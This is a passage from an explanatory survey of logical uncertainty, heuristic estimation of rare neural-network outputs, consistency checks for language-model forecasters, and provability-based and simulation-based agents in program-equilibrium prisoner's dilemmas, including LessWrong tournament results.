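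In the limit, such an agent receives on average at least as much reward as any option whose payoff a fast program can guarantee. It can also handle decisions that an agent who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs cannot. In one of these, option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew it would choose A would know that B was worth 1 and switch, contradicting what it knew. The bidding agent learns to choose A because it never receives any reward from B.

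Oesterheld and colleagues say logical induction partly inspired their theory, which is much easier to scale down. Their agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and a designer can restrict these to, say, all three-layer neural networks. The agent directs its computation at the decisions it faces, whereas a logical inductor has no way to choose which questions to work on.

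The guarantees still hold only in the limit, and progress toward it can be slow. Under the paper's example allowance rule, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, so hypothesis 100 would need more than 10^4,000 rounds to collect one unit. With √n in place of n, which also meets the paper's conditions, it would need about 25 million. Oesterheld and colleagues do not report an implementation. They argue that no theory can give the right odds in practice on an open problem such as Goldbach's conjecture, and they leave open whether theirs can help build better real-world systems.

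### Best guesses from arguments

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a conjecture long before anyone proves it. One example is the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, that differ by two. Near a million, about 7.2% of numbers are prime. If whether x is prime were independent of whether x + 2 is, both would be prime about 0.5% of the time, and similar estimates for larger numbers suggest that twin primes never run out. But the same reasoning also implies that there are infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes, x and x + 1, which is wrong because one of any two neighbours is even. An estimate that assumes independence is therefore a default, which has to be revised when someone notices a connection between the numbers.

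Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to turn this kind of reasoning into a program. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies mathematical ways to understand and align AI systems. The presumption of independence is the rule that, without evidence of a link between two quantities, the best guess for the average of their product is the product of their averages. A proof checker takes a claim and a proof, and outputs nothing about whether the claim is true unless the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator, as they define it, would take a claim and any number of informal arguments and always return a best guess.

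One of their examples is a small logic circuit with three random input bits. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is 1. If we treat all gates as independent, each intermediate gate has a 3/8 chance of being 1, so the chance that the output is 1 is (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. But the two gates share an input, so they tend to have the same value. The output is actually 1 for only two of the eight input combinations, or 25%. A good estimator would start near 47% and move towards 25% when given an argument that the gates share an input.

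Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have, such as giving the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments. They knew of none that had all six, and their best attempt often returned probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

This work shares the aim of logical induction, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that could judge an argument itself, whereas a logical inductor learns from track records. They point out that a logical inductor would not become more confident about twin primes on seeing the argument above, though it would eventually learn to trust such arguments after they had predicted enough other results.

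### Rare outputs of neural networks

A failure that occurs once in a hundred million inputs is hard to find by testing, but it can matter if a system handles billions of inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied the presumption of independence to this problem. They used three small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often each model would pick a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) when given random text from one of eight sources, such as Spanish words or Python code.

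They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per source to get the true frequencies, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. In that many random trials, a token with a probability of one in ten million would have less than a 1% chance of appearing even once.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. They look for inputs that produce the token, sample those inputs more often, and then correct for the oversampling. If a method samples an input 1,000 times more often, each success on that input counts as one thousandth of a success.

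| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | Takes a random walk through inputs, favoring those that bring the model closer to the token | Best on the larger models |
| Independent token gradient importance sampling | Raises the odds of input tokens that push towards the target, treating each position separately | Best on the smaller models |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Splits the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them as if they were independent | Worse than both importance sampling methods |
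| Gaussian logit difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score | Barely better than a constant guess |

Quadratic logit decomposition is the method that comes from heuristic estimators. With 65,536 samples of each part, it can form 4.3 billion combinations without running the model again. It beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in it because importance sampling fails whenever the triggering inputs are too hard to find. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of the scrambling function SHA-256, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

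Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this ranking depended on the scoring. On the same benchmark, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which Wu and Hilton's score treats as an infinite error. Wu and Hilton had avoided these infinite errors by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Their score also penalizes low estimates much more than high ones. An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high receives 1.4. This favors quadratic logit decomposition, which tends to overestimate.

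Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on the model's internal states. It breaks the rare event into a series of more likely steps, keeping the states that come closest to producing the token and searching around them for closer ones. A probability of 10^-8 might become eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better.

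The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved to simpler networks and a more specific goal. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC set out in 2025 to beat random sampling by working out a network's behavior from its structure. For example, if a disaster requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance, about three million samples are enough to estimate each event's probability separately and multiply them to get 10^-18. Sampling the disaster directly would take about 10^18 samples.

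The first published result is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which covers multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights. Their program estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. It starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the internal values, how they vary together, and some of the ways their distribution departs from a bell curve. It ignores the more complicated departures, which are usually small in a wide random network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, in some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

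By the scale of implementation used earlier, this is a working prototype for one narrow task, because nobody picked the networks by hand and sampling is a serious rival. The basic algorithm comes directly from an appendix to the 2022 paper on heuristic estimators. But the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the program often takes longer to run than sampling and doesn't yet work on trained networks, where the departures it ignores can matter much more. ARC also says it found the details that made the method accurate only after it made beating sampling its goal. Unlike the 2022 list of desirable properties, that goal gave researchers a number to improve.

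The work is ultimately meant for trained networks. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Making money from inconsistent forecasts

A forecast about next year's election can't be scored until the election happens, but contradictions between forecasts can be detected immediately. Suppose a language model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it won't. Someone who sells one share in each outcome at those prices, with the winning share paying $1, collects $1.20 and later pays out $1, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents.

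Paleka and colleagues turned this into a general measure in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). A trader facing fixed prices could repeat the trade without limit, so they compare scores instead. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Whether or not the bill passes, the model gave 60% to the right answer on one question and 40% on the other, for a total of ln 0.6 + ln 0.4 = −1.427. An arbitrageur who answers 50% to both questions scores 2 × ln 0.5 = −1.386. The guaranteed gain of 0.041 measures the model's inconsistency. Had the model answered 90% to both, the gain would have been 1.02.

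A program called ArbitrageForecaster uses the same calculation to correct the model's answers. It replaces them with the arbitrageur's, so here it would return 50% for both questions.

Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with lower inconsistency scores also tended to prove more accurate once the outcomes were known. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a model that answered 50% to every question would be useless as a forecaster but still pass the negation check perfectly.

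The consistency checks closely resemble logical induction, but the idea they share is older than both. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used sure losses to argue for the rules of probability in the 1920s and 1930s. Logical induction extends the idea to every pattern that a fast program could exploit over infinite time. The consistency checks cover only a short list of logical relations, but in return they produce a number after a finite test, which the logical induction criterion can't do. The checks would immediately flag the contradictory prices that Flint's program gave to its sentences about the sky.

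Current models still fail tests of this kind. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods for improving calibration did not reduce this rate.

### Language models and unproved mathematics

Language models can now put a probability on almost any mathematical claim, which was the aim of the theory of logical uncertainty. The closest evidence on how good those probabilities are comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026). They compared ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's stated chances of resolving 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis with its actual results, using the proof checker Lean to verify its proofs. They call the probabilities "numerically miscalibrated but directionally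 correct". The model did not have a fixed budget for each conjecture, so the results are only a rough standard for judging its forecasts.

Predicting one's own success also differs from judging whether a statement is true. A mathematician can be nearly certain that there are infinitely many twin primes and equally certain of being unable to prove it. No published study appears to have measured how well calibrated models are about the truth of unproved statements.

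Such a study is now feasible because models settle open conjectures quickly enough to supply the answers. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that models resolved 147 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, on a budget of $50 per attempt. Researchers could ask a model for probabilities first, wait for proofs and disproofs, and then score it. The conjectures settled first are probably the easiest, and researchers would have to allow for that. They would also need to compare the model with a simple baseline. If 90% of the settled conjectures turned out to be true, a program that answered 90% every time would be perfectly calibrated without analyzing any of them.

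If a model did well on such a test, logical induction would deserve little of the credit. Developers train language models to predict text and then reward them for good answers, and neither step uses a market of traders or a list of desirable properties for probabilities. The models also avoid a difficulty that the theory left unsolved, because they work on the question someone asks. The case for crediting logical induction would be stronger if developers trained a model to resist arbitrage, or if the theory had predicted which mistakes models would make.

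ARC wants to use heuristic estimators to explain language models that already exist. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of choosing maths problems at random from some simple family and asking GPT-5.6 to solve them. The only way to learn its success rate now is to run it and count its correct answers. ARC hopes to predict the rate from the model's internal workings, much as mathematicians estimate how many twin primes there are without listing them.

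## How are modal agents run on a computer, and what do those programs leave out?

Modal agents act only on what they can prove about their opponents, rather than assigning a probability to each thing an opponent might do. Researchers have software that works out, without searching for proofs, exactly how any two modal agents would act toward each other.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues use the name CliqueBot for the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is easy to run, because a computer can compare two texts almost instantly. Two researchers invented it independently in the 1980s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter version of Barasz and colleagues' work, that J. V. Howard wrote his in BASIC, while R. Preston McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion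 theory. Because the two versions were written differently, they would have defected against each other.

FairBot replaces the comparison with a search for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

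It is less obvious that two FairBots cooperate when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both proof searches must fail and both programs must defect. Andrew Critch reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question. All of them, and Critch himself, got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

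Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. Peano Arithmetic can verify this implication from the text of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it proves S. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this result.

The argument doesn't depend on how anyone wrote the programs, so a FairBot in BASIC cooperates with a FairBot in Python. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other. If one assumes Peano Arithmetic is consistent and the other assumes it is inconsistent, they still cooperate, because both systems contain the ordinary arithmetic that the argument needs.

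FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, when defecting would earn 3 points instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues defend taking the extra point by comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but doesn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading the cold.

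Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot passes the DefectBot check, but CooperateBot fails it. Without this check, PrudentBot would treat the two alike, because it can prove that both cooperate with it.

For the DefectBot check, PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming consistency. Without the stronger system, PrudentBot would defect against its own copy.

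### Replacing proofs with numbered worlds

Barasz and colleagues write FairBot as a formula. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when □(X cooperates with FairBot) is true, where □ means "it is provable that". A modal agent is one that chooses its action by a formula like this, in which every mention of the opponent's moves is inside a □. The formula can also mention the opponent's moves against simpler modal agents, as PrudentBot's does with DefectBot.

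Formulas of this kind belong to provability logic, which has a mechanical test for them. The test evaluates each formula on a series of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Within a world, "and", "or" and "not" work as usual. The special rule is that "S is provable" counts as true in a world if S is true in every lower-numbered world. As the numbers rise, each agent's action eventually stops changing, and that final action is the real one. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares the method to checking a sentence of ordinary logic with a truth table instead of writing a proof. (A Kripke frame is a set of worlds arranged in this way.)

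World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement counts as provable there, even 0 = 1. This world represents the possibility that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, which Peano Arithmetic can't disprove.

| World | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
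| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| 3 and above | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

When two FairBots meet, both cooperate at world 0, because everything counts as provable there. At world 1, the only lower world is 0, where both cooperate, so each one's cooperation counts as provable and both cooperate again. The same reasoning applies at every later world.

DefectBot defects in every world. FairBot cooperates with it at world 0, where every statement counts as provable. At world 1, "DefectBot cooperates" no longer counts as provable because it is false at world 0, so FairBot defects. FairBot also defects at every later world, because world 0 lies below all of them.

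PrudentBot takes one world longer to reach its final action against CooperateBot. Its DefectBot check tests whether the statement "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is provable. CooperateBot never defects, so the statement is true only at world 0, where Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. The check passes at world 0, as every provability check does, and at world 1, because the statement is true at world 0. It fails at world 2 because the statement is false at world 1, and from then on PrudentBot defects.

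A computer can do this very quickly. As the program moves up through the worlds, a claim that something is provable can change only once, from true to false. If none of these claims changes between one world and the next, none will change later. A match whose formulas contain b such claims therefore needs at most b + 2 worlds. PrudentBot's match with CooperateBot has three such claims, and the program can stop after four worlds.

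Two of the authors wrote a program in the language Haskell that checks the paper's results this way, and LaVictoire and colleagues say it calculates the agents' actions efficiently. Sevilla Molina wrote another in the Wolfram Language, a commercial language for mathematics. He calls it hugely inefficient but suggests it for anyone who wants to work out a couple of matches.

The worlds also help with small theoretical questions. *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether FairBot is the only agent that cooperates with itself, can't be exploited and doesn't check how its opponent treats anyone else. A commenter, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, found another, which cooperates if it is provable that the opponent's cooperation is provable. Against DefectBot, this agent cooperates at worlds 0 and 1, while FairBot cooperates only at world 0. The extra world makes the new agent fail PrudentBot's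 check, so PrudentBot defects against it.

### Formulas in place of source code

All of these programs are evaluators that take two formulas and return two actions, whereas the theory is about agents that receive each other's source code and search for proofs about it. Suppose someone submits a 200-line Python program that behaves like FairBot. The evaluator can't use it until a person works out what the program does and enters the right formula. This translation can't be fully automated, because no program can decide for every other program whether it behaves like FairBot. CliqueBot has no formula, since it treats two programs differently even if they always behave the same way.

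Barasz and colleagues prove that modal agents' actions against each other depend only on their formulas, so an evaluator would report those actions correctly if the agents had unlimited time to search for proofs. But LaVictoire and colleagues call the agents "computationally intractable" and give them an oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a statement is provable. Critch says such agents cannot run on a physical computer.

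The 2014 paper introduces its agents as algorithms, then switches to formulas for the proofs, which it calls a "bait-and-switch". Barasz and colleagues justify the switch on the grounds that all of their tools have versions for proofs of limited length, so "with the right parameters" their theorems also hold for programs that always finish. They present their results as showing that this kind of decision-making is possible, not that it is practical.

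### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that consider only proofs up to a limited length. His FairBot_k cooperates if a proof of at most k characters shows that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. The theorem concerns a sentence p(k) about the number k, such as "two copies of FairBot_k cooperate". Suppose the proof system can prove, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two copies of FairBot_k, f(k) is k.

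The theorem applies only if f(k) grows fast enough. The system has to verify some of its own proofs, and a proof that another proof exists may be longer than the original. Critch writes E(n) for a bound on the length needed to verify a proof of n characters. The relevant proofs have lengths roughly proportional to log k, so for every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed any constant multiple of E(c log k). Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system. The requirement would then be easy to meet, because f(k) would only have to grow faster than log k, which grows much more slowly than k.

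The system's notation for numbers also matters. The code of FairBot_k contains k, so a proof about it must include k. The traditional notation of Peano Arithmetic uses one S for each unit, writing 5 as SSSSS0, so a budget of 10^100 characters would not be enough to write the number 10^100. Critch therefore requires a notation such as binary, in which the same number takes 333 digits.

A proof of cooperation can then fit within the budget because one general proof covers every k above the threshold. If this general proof has N characters, Critch estimates that adapting it to a particular k gives a proof of about 2N + log k characters, plus a constant. The length therefore grows very slowly with k. If N were a million, the proof for k = 10^100 would have a little over two million characters, with log k adding only about 333. The proof shows what the search will find without going through the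 search step by step.

Critch extends the result to agents with different code and different limits. Each agent's budget must include an allowance that depends on the length of its opponent's code. If E(n) is proportional to n, an allowance slightly above 6 × L² is enough for an opponent of L characters, or about six million characters for a 1,000-character opponent. Both budgets must still be above some threshold before the allowance is added.

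*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) renames FairBot_k to DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compares it with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when k is large, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. Most computer science graduate students guessed the DUPOC result wrong, even after a few minutes to think about and discuss it.

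James Payor found a simpler route to cooperation. The usual proof of Löb's theorem constructs a sentence that refers to its own provability, but Payor's lemma doesn't need one. Let E be the sentence "everyone cooperates", and let each agent cooperate if it can prove "if E is provable, then E". Suppose E is provable. Then "if E is provable, then E" is also provable, because an "if" statement follows from its conclusion. The agents find that proof and cooperate, so E is true. This proves "if E is provable, then E", which is the statement the agents need to prove, so they cooperate.

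As *Is there only one FairBot?* notes, Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's in provability logic, so an evaluator gives the same results for both. The shorter argument could still matter for agents with limited resources, because it has fewer steps whose lengths need bounds.

None of this gives a figure for k. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, lists the size of the threshold as unsolved. The best evidence so far comes from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), which works out the theory for one fully specified proof system. It proves that verifying a proof takes at most a polynomial number of characters, but the polynomial has degree 16, where Critch had expected degree 1. The theorem still holds, but even with all constants set to 1, k permanently overtakes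 the sixteenth power of log k (in base 2) only when k reaches about 3 × 10^32. The true threshold may be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound on the number of characters needed. Duclaux and colleagues show that thresholds exist but don't calculate them, even for a FairBot facing CooperateBot.

### Proving that a search has failed

Limiting proof length is harder for PrudentBot than for FairBot. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none, so PrudentBot has to prove that this search fails. The original PrudentBot does this by assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues study a version whose proofs can each be at most k characters long, against a FairBot with the same limit. This PrudentBot has to prove, in at most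 k characters, that FairBot's search through every proof of up to k characters finds nothing.

That can't always be done. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, but no proof of k characters or fewer shows that it does. A proof that the search fails could be turned into a proof that AntiBot defects with little added length, so it can't be much shorter than k characters either.

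PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy if the proofs it needs fit within its budget, and defects against both otherwise. Whether the proofs fit depends on an open problem in logic about how long a proof a system needs to show that it has no proof of a contradiction in n characters or fewer. Logicians know that the length must be at least some fixed power of n, but not whether about n characters are enough.

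The claim that all the 2014 theorems carry over to limited agents is therefore unproved for the simplest limited version of the paper's best agent. A larger budget for the DefectBot check would probably help, because a system can always prove that a particular finite search fails if the proof can be long enough. The claim's qualifier "with the right parameters" allows for a larger budget.

### Can AI provers do the searching?

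The straightforward way to run FairBot_k is to generate every text of up to k characters and check whether it is a valid proof of the right sentence. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 3.5 × 10^29 texts of 20 characters. A computer that checked a trillion of them per second would need 11 billion years, and each additional character multiplies the time by 30. Twenty characters would hardly be enough to state what the proof is about. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence must identify both programs. The number of possible texts of two million characters has almost three million digits.

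Practical provers build proofs from valid steps, rather than working through texts in order, and use experience to choose promising steps. AI systems have become very good at this. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* is a 2026 project with nine programs that read each other's code. People proved all 45 results about the programs' matches by hand in the proof checker Lean, and an AI pipeline then proved 40 of them again on its own.

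In about two months, agents built on Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in Duclaux and colleagues' library. About 96,000 of those lines prove a polynomial bound on the resources needed to verify proofs, for which Critch had relied on an estimate. The library covers 78 pairings of 12 programs, settling 69 and showing that the other nine depend on the open problem about consistency proofs. Earlier, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein had formalised Löb's theorem in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs.

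The Lean work also exposed a mistake. Critch, Dennis and Russell had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and they said it would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large enough search budget it defects against everyone. If the program found a proof of the sentence, it would defect, which would make the sentence true because its "if" part would be false. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The agent that takes five dollars instead of ten goes wrong in the same way. Nobody could have caught this error by running the program, because the search would take too long.

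All of these are proofs about the agents, produced outside the game. They show that FairBot_k would find a certain proof if it carried out its search, but they don't contain that proof, and no agent runs a search. Duclaux and colleagues say they prove what the programs do instead of running them because the search is "computationally impractical".

An AI prover can't simply replace FairBot's proof search. The argument that two FairBots cooperate relies on each one finding a proof whenever a short enough one exists, and nobody knows how to prove that about a neural network. In a comment on *Is there only one FairBot?*, a reader sketches a system in which agents call a real prover, which must only meet two conditions: it never approves a false statement, and it always stops. Those conditions are enough to keep a FairBot from being exploited, but a prover that always answered "no proof found"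 would meet both, and two FairBots using it would defect. The reader adds that the prover should ideally look for calls to itself and try to resolve the circularity.

A programmer might avoid the difficulty by keeping the exhaustive search as a fallback. The program would first check a candidate proof supplied by an AI prover, and would go through every proof of up to k characters only if the candidate was invalid. Its action would match FairBot_k's whatever the AI supplied, so Critch's theorem would still apply. It would finish quickly if the candidate was valid. The AI prover would also stay outside the program's code, so proofs about the program wouldn't have to describe a network with billions of parameters.

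This would work only when there is a proof to find. Against DefectBot, every candidate would be invalid, so the program would start a search it could never finish. It could safely give up after an hour and defect, but it might then miss a short enough proof, so the theorem would no longer apply to it.

Nobody appears to have built such a program. The reader who sketched the system with a real prover wrote "Maybe I should vibe-code this", meaning have an AI write it. Ondras says in *Lean-Verified Handshake* that existing work on program equilibrium either assumes that agents read each other's code or has not been implemented, and proposes a binding commitment device for agents that can't read each other's code. In September 2026, Levine still listed a basic experiment for a mathematician to try: choose two specific agents and a weak proof system, run the limited search, and record the smallest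 k at which the agents cooperate.

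## What happened when programs that read each other's source code played real games?

FairBot's proof search takes too long to run, but programs can use an opponent's code in ways that need less computation. In 2013, Alex Mennen organised a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's source code on LessWrong, an online forum where many agent foundations researchers write. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists the scores of all 21 entries.

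The entries were written in Scheme, a version of Lisp. Each program played one round against every other program. It received the opponent's source code as input and had ten seconds to return C or D. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier example, so each program would have scored 40 points over its 20 matches if all had cooperated, and 20 if all had defected.

The top three programs scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the opponent's code and played at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected 80% of the time, and the other two cooperated or defected with equal probability.

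### How entrants used the code

Many entrants ran the opponent's code with Scheme's eval command instead of analysing its text. Mennen's example entry ran the opponent against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and cooperated if the opponent did. This test is quick but easy to cheat. For example, an entrant called Quinn submitted a program that cooperated with CooperateBot and defected against every other program.

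A stricter test is for a program to simulate the opponent playing against it. This requires the program's own source code, which the rules didn't supply, so some entrants wrote quines, which are programs that can reproduce their own text. But if the opponent uses the same test, the two programs simulate each other without end. Several entries ran a timer alongside the simulation and defected if it took too long. Quinn tried to exploit programs without a timer by submitting one that waited nine seconds before defecting, so any opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and lose a point.

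| Entry | How it used the opponent's code | What went wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| selbram | Simulated the opponent, and also checked that the opponent could reproduce its own code exactly | No opponent satisfied it, so it always defected | 34 |
| nshepperd | Simulated whether the opponent would cooperate in return for cooperation | Crashed whenever the code it simulated used eval | 25 |
| HonoreDB | Ran the opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot | Ran out of time against Quinn's program | 23 |
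| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Searched the text for "quine", "eval" and "thread" | Cooperated with selbram's program because it contained "quine", and would have cooperated with a plain DefectBot because it contained none of the three words | 20 |

None of the entries described in the discussion searched for proofs. The closest was nshepperd's, which began as a variation on PrudentBot but used simulation. Before the deadline, one commenter had advised against a proof-based entry because it would need a theorem prover that could prove things about itself and the opponent's prover.

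### How much of the ranking was luck

Several commenters warned that random play made the ranking unreliable. Three people had submitted programs that always cooperated, and these scored 24, 26 and 28 although they behaved identically. This four-point spread was wider than the gap between first and third place. One commenter then ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores.

| Entry | Original score | Average of 100 runs |
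|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 |
| So8res | 33 | 32.93 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 |

Sy's program fell to third, and the two that played with equal odds fell to sixth and seventh, so random play was not the best strategy, even against these opponents. The new leaders were hardly more encouraging for the theory. Quinn's program defected against everyone except the three CooperateBots, and selbram's defected against everyone. Another commenter found that, of the programs that had cooperated with selbram's, all but two would always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. Those programs had failed at the easiest task in reading an opponent's code, which was to recognise one that never cooperates.

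Entries averaged about 29.5 points over the 100 runs, roughly halfway between the scores for universal defection and universal cooperation. The conditions were partly to blame. Several entrants barely knew Scheme, and one noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself but didn't bother to change it. A commenter thought the most ambitious entrants had focused on outwitting one another and neglected simple opponents. The tournament is better evidence of what volunteers could write in a few weeks than of what such programs could achieve.

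A second tournament, which tetronian2 ran on the same forum in 2014, made simulation easier. The programs, written in Haskell, could run each other but couldn't see each other's source code, and they were penalized less for running out of time. They played 100 rounds per match instead of one. The three most successful of the 11 entries all simulated their opponents to check whether defection would be punished, and cooperated if it would. The regress was less of a problem here because a program could simulate only the rounds still to come, so the chain of simulations stopped at round 100. But players can also sustain cooperation over many rounds just by reacting to each other's past moves, so simulation contributed less to this success than it might seem.

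### A coin toss that ends the regress

A user called solipsist also posted a neater solution in the discussion of the 2013 tournament. Caspar Oesterheld analysed it in a 2019 paper, *Robust program equilibrium*, and called it εGroundedFairBot. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

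Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.05. Each copy has a 95% chance of starting a simulation, the simulated program has a 95% chance of starting another, and so on. The average chain has 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations, and only about 0.6% of chains reach 100. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate every time.

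Neither player would gain by submitting something else. A program that always defects gets 3 points in 5% of games and 1 point in the rest, for an average of 1.1, compared with 2 for a cooperator. Sy's program would average 1.28. Its random choice in a simulation may differ from its choice in the real game, but a program that defects more often also does so more often in simulations, so its opponent cooperates less often. With these payoffs, cooperating is the best reply for any ε below one half.

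Unlike FairBot, which never cooperates with a defector, this program does so in 5% of games. But it is easy to write, and it works against opponents that nobody could prove anything about, such as a large neural network. It would also have had time for Quinn's nine-second wait, because it runs its opponent only once. It still needs its opponent to halt eventually, and Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined for programs that never halt against each other.

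The two approaches are compatible. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that εGroundedFairBot and a FairBot that searches for proofs cooperate with each other, and that neither player would gain by switching programs. Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as closely related, because a completed simulation proves what the simulated program does.

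The method breaks down with three players. Each program now has to simulate two others, so with ε at 0.05, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 more. The tenth level would average more than 600 simulations, and only about 5% of runs would finish. Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this growth but can leave a program unable to tell whom to punish. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3.

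Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and looks back on that many steps of an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates every player at each earlier step, giving them the list with its first few numbers removed. The simulated programs have fewer steps to look back on, so the process has to stop. The shared list lets programs sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could hold that player down to. Without it, they can sustain only some of these outcomes.

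Following this algorithm literally can still take many program runs. With three players and 19 steps, it takes 4^19, or about 275 billion. Most of these are repeats, so a system that stored each result would need fewer than 60 runs.

### Language models as programmers

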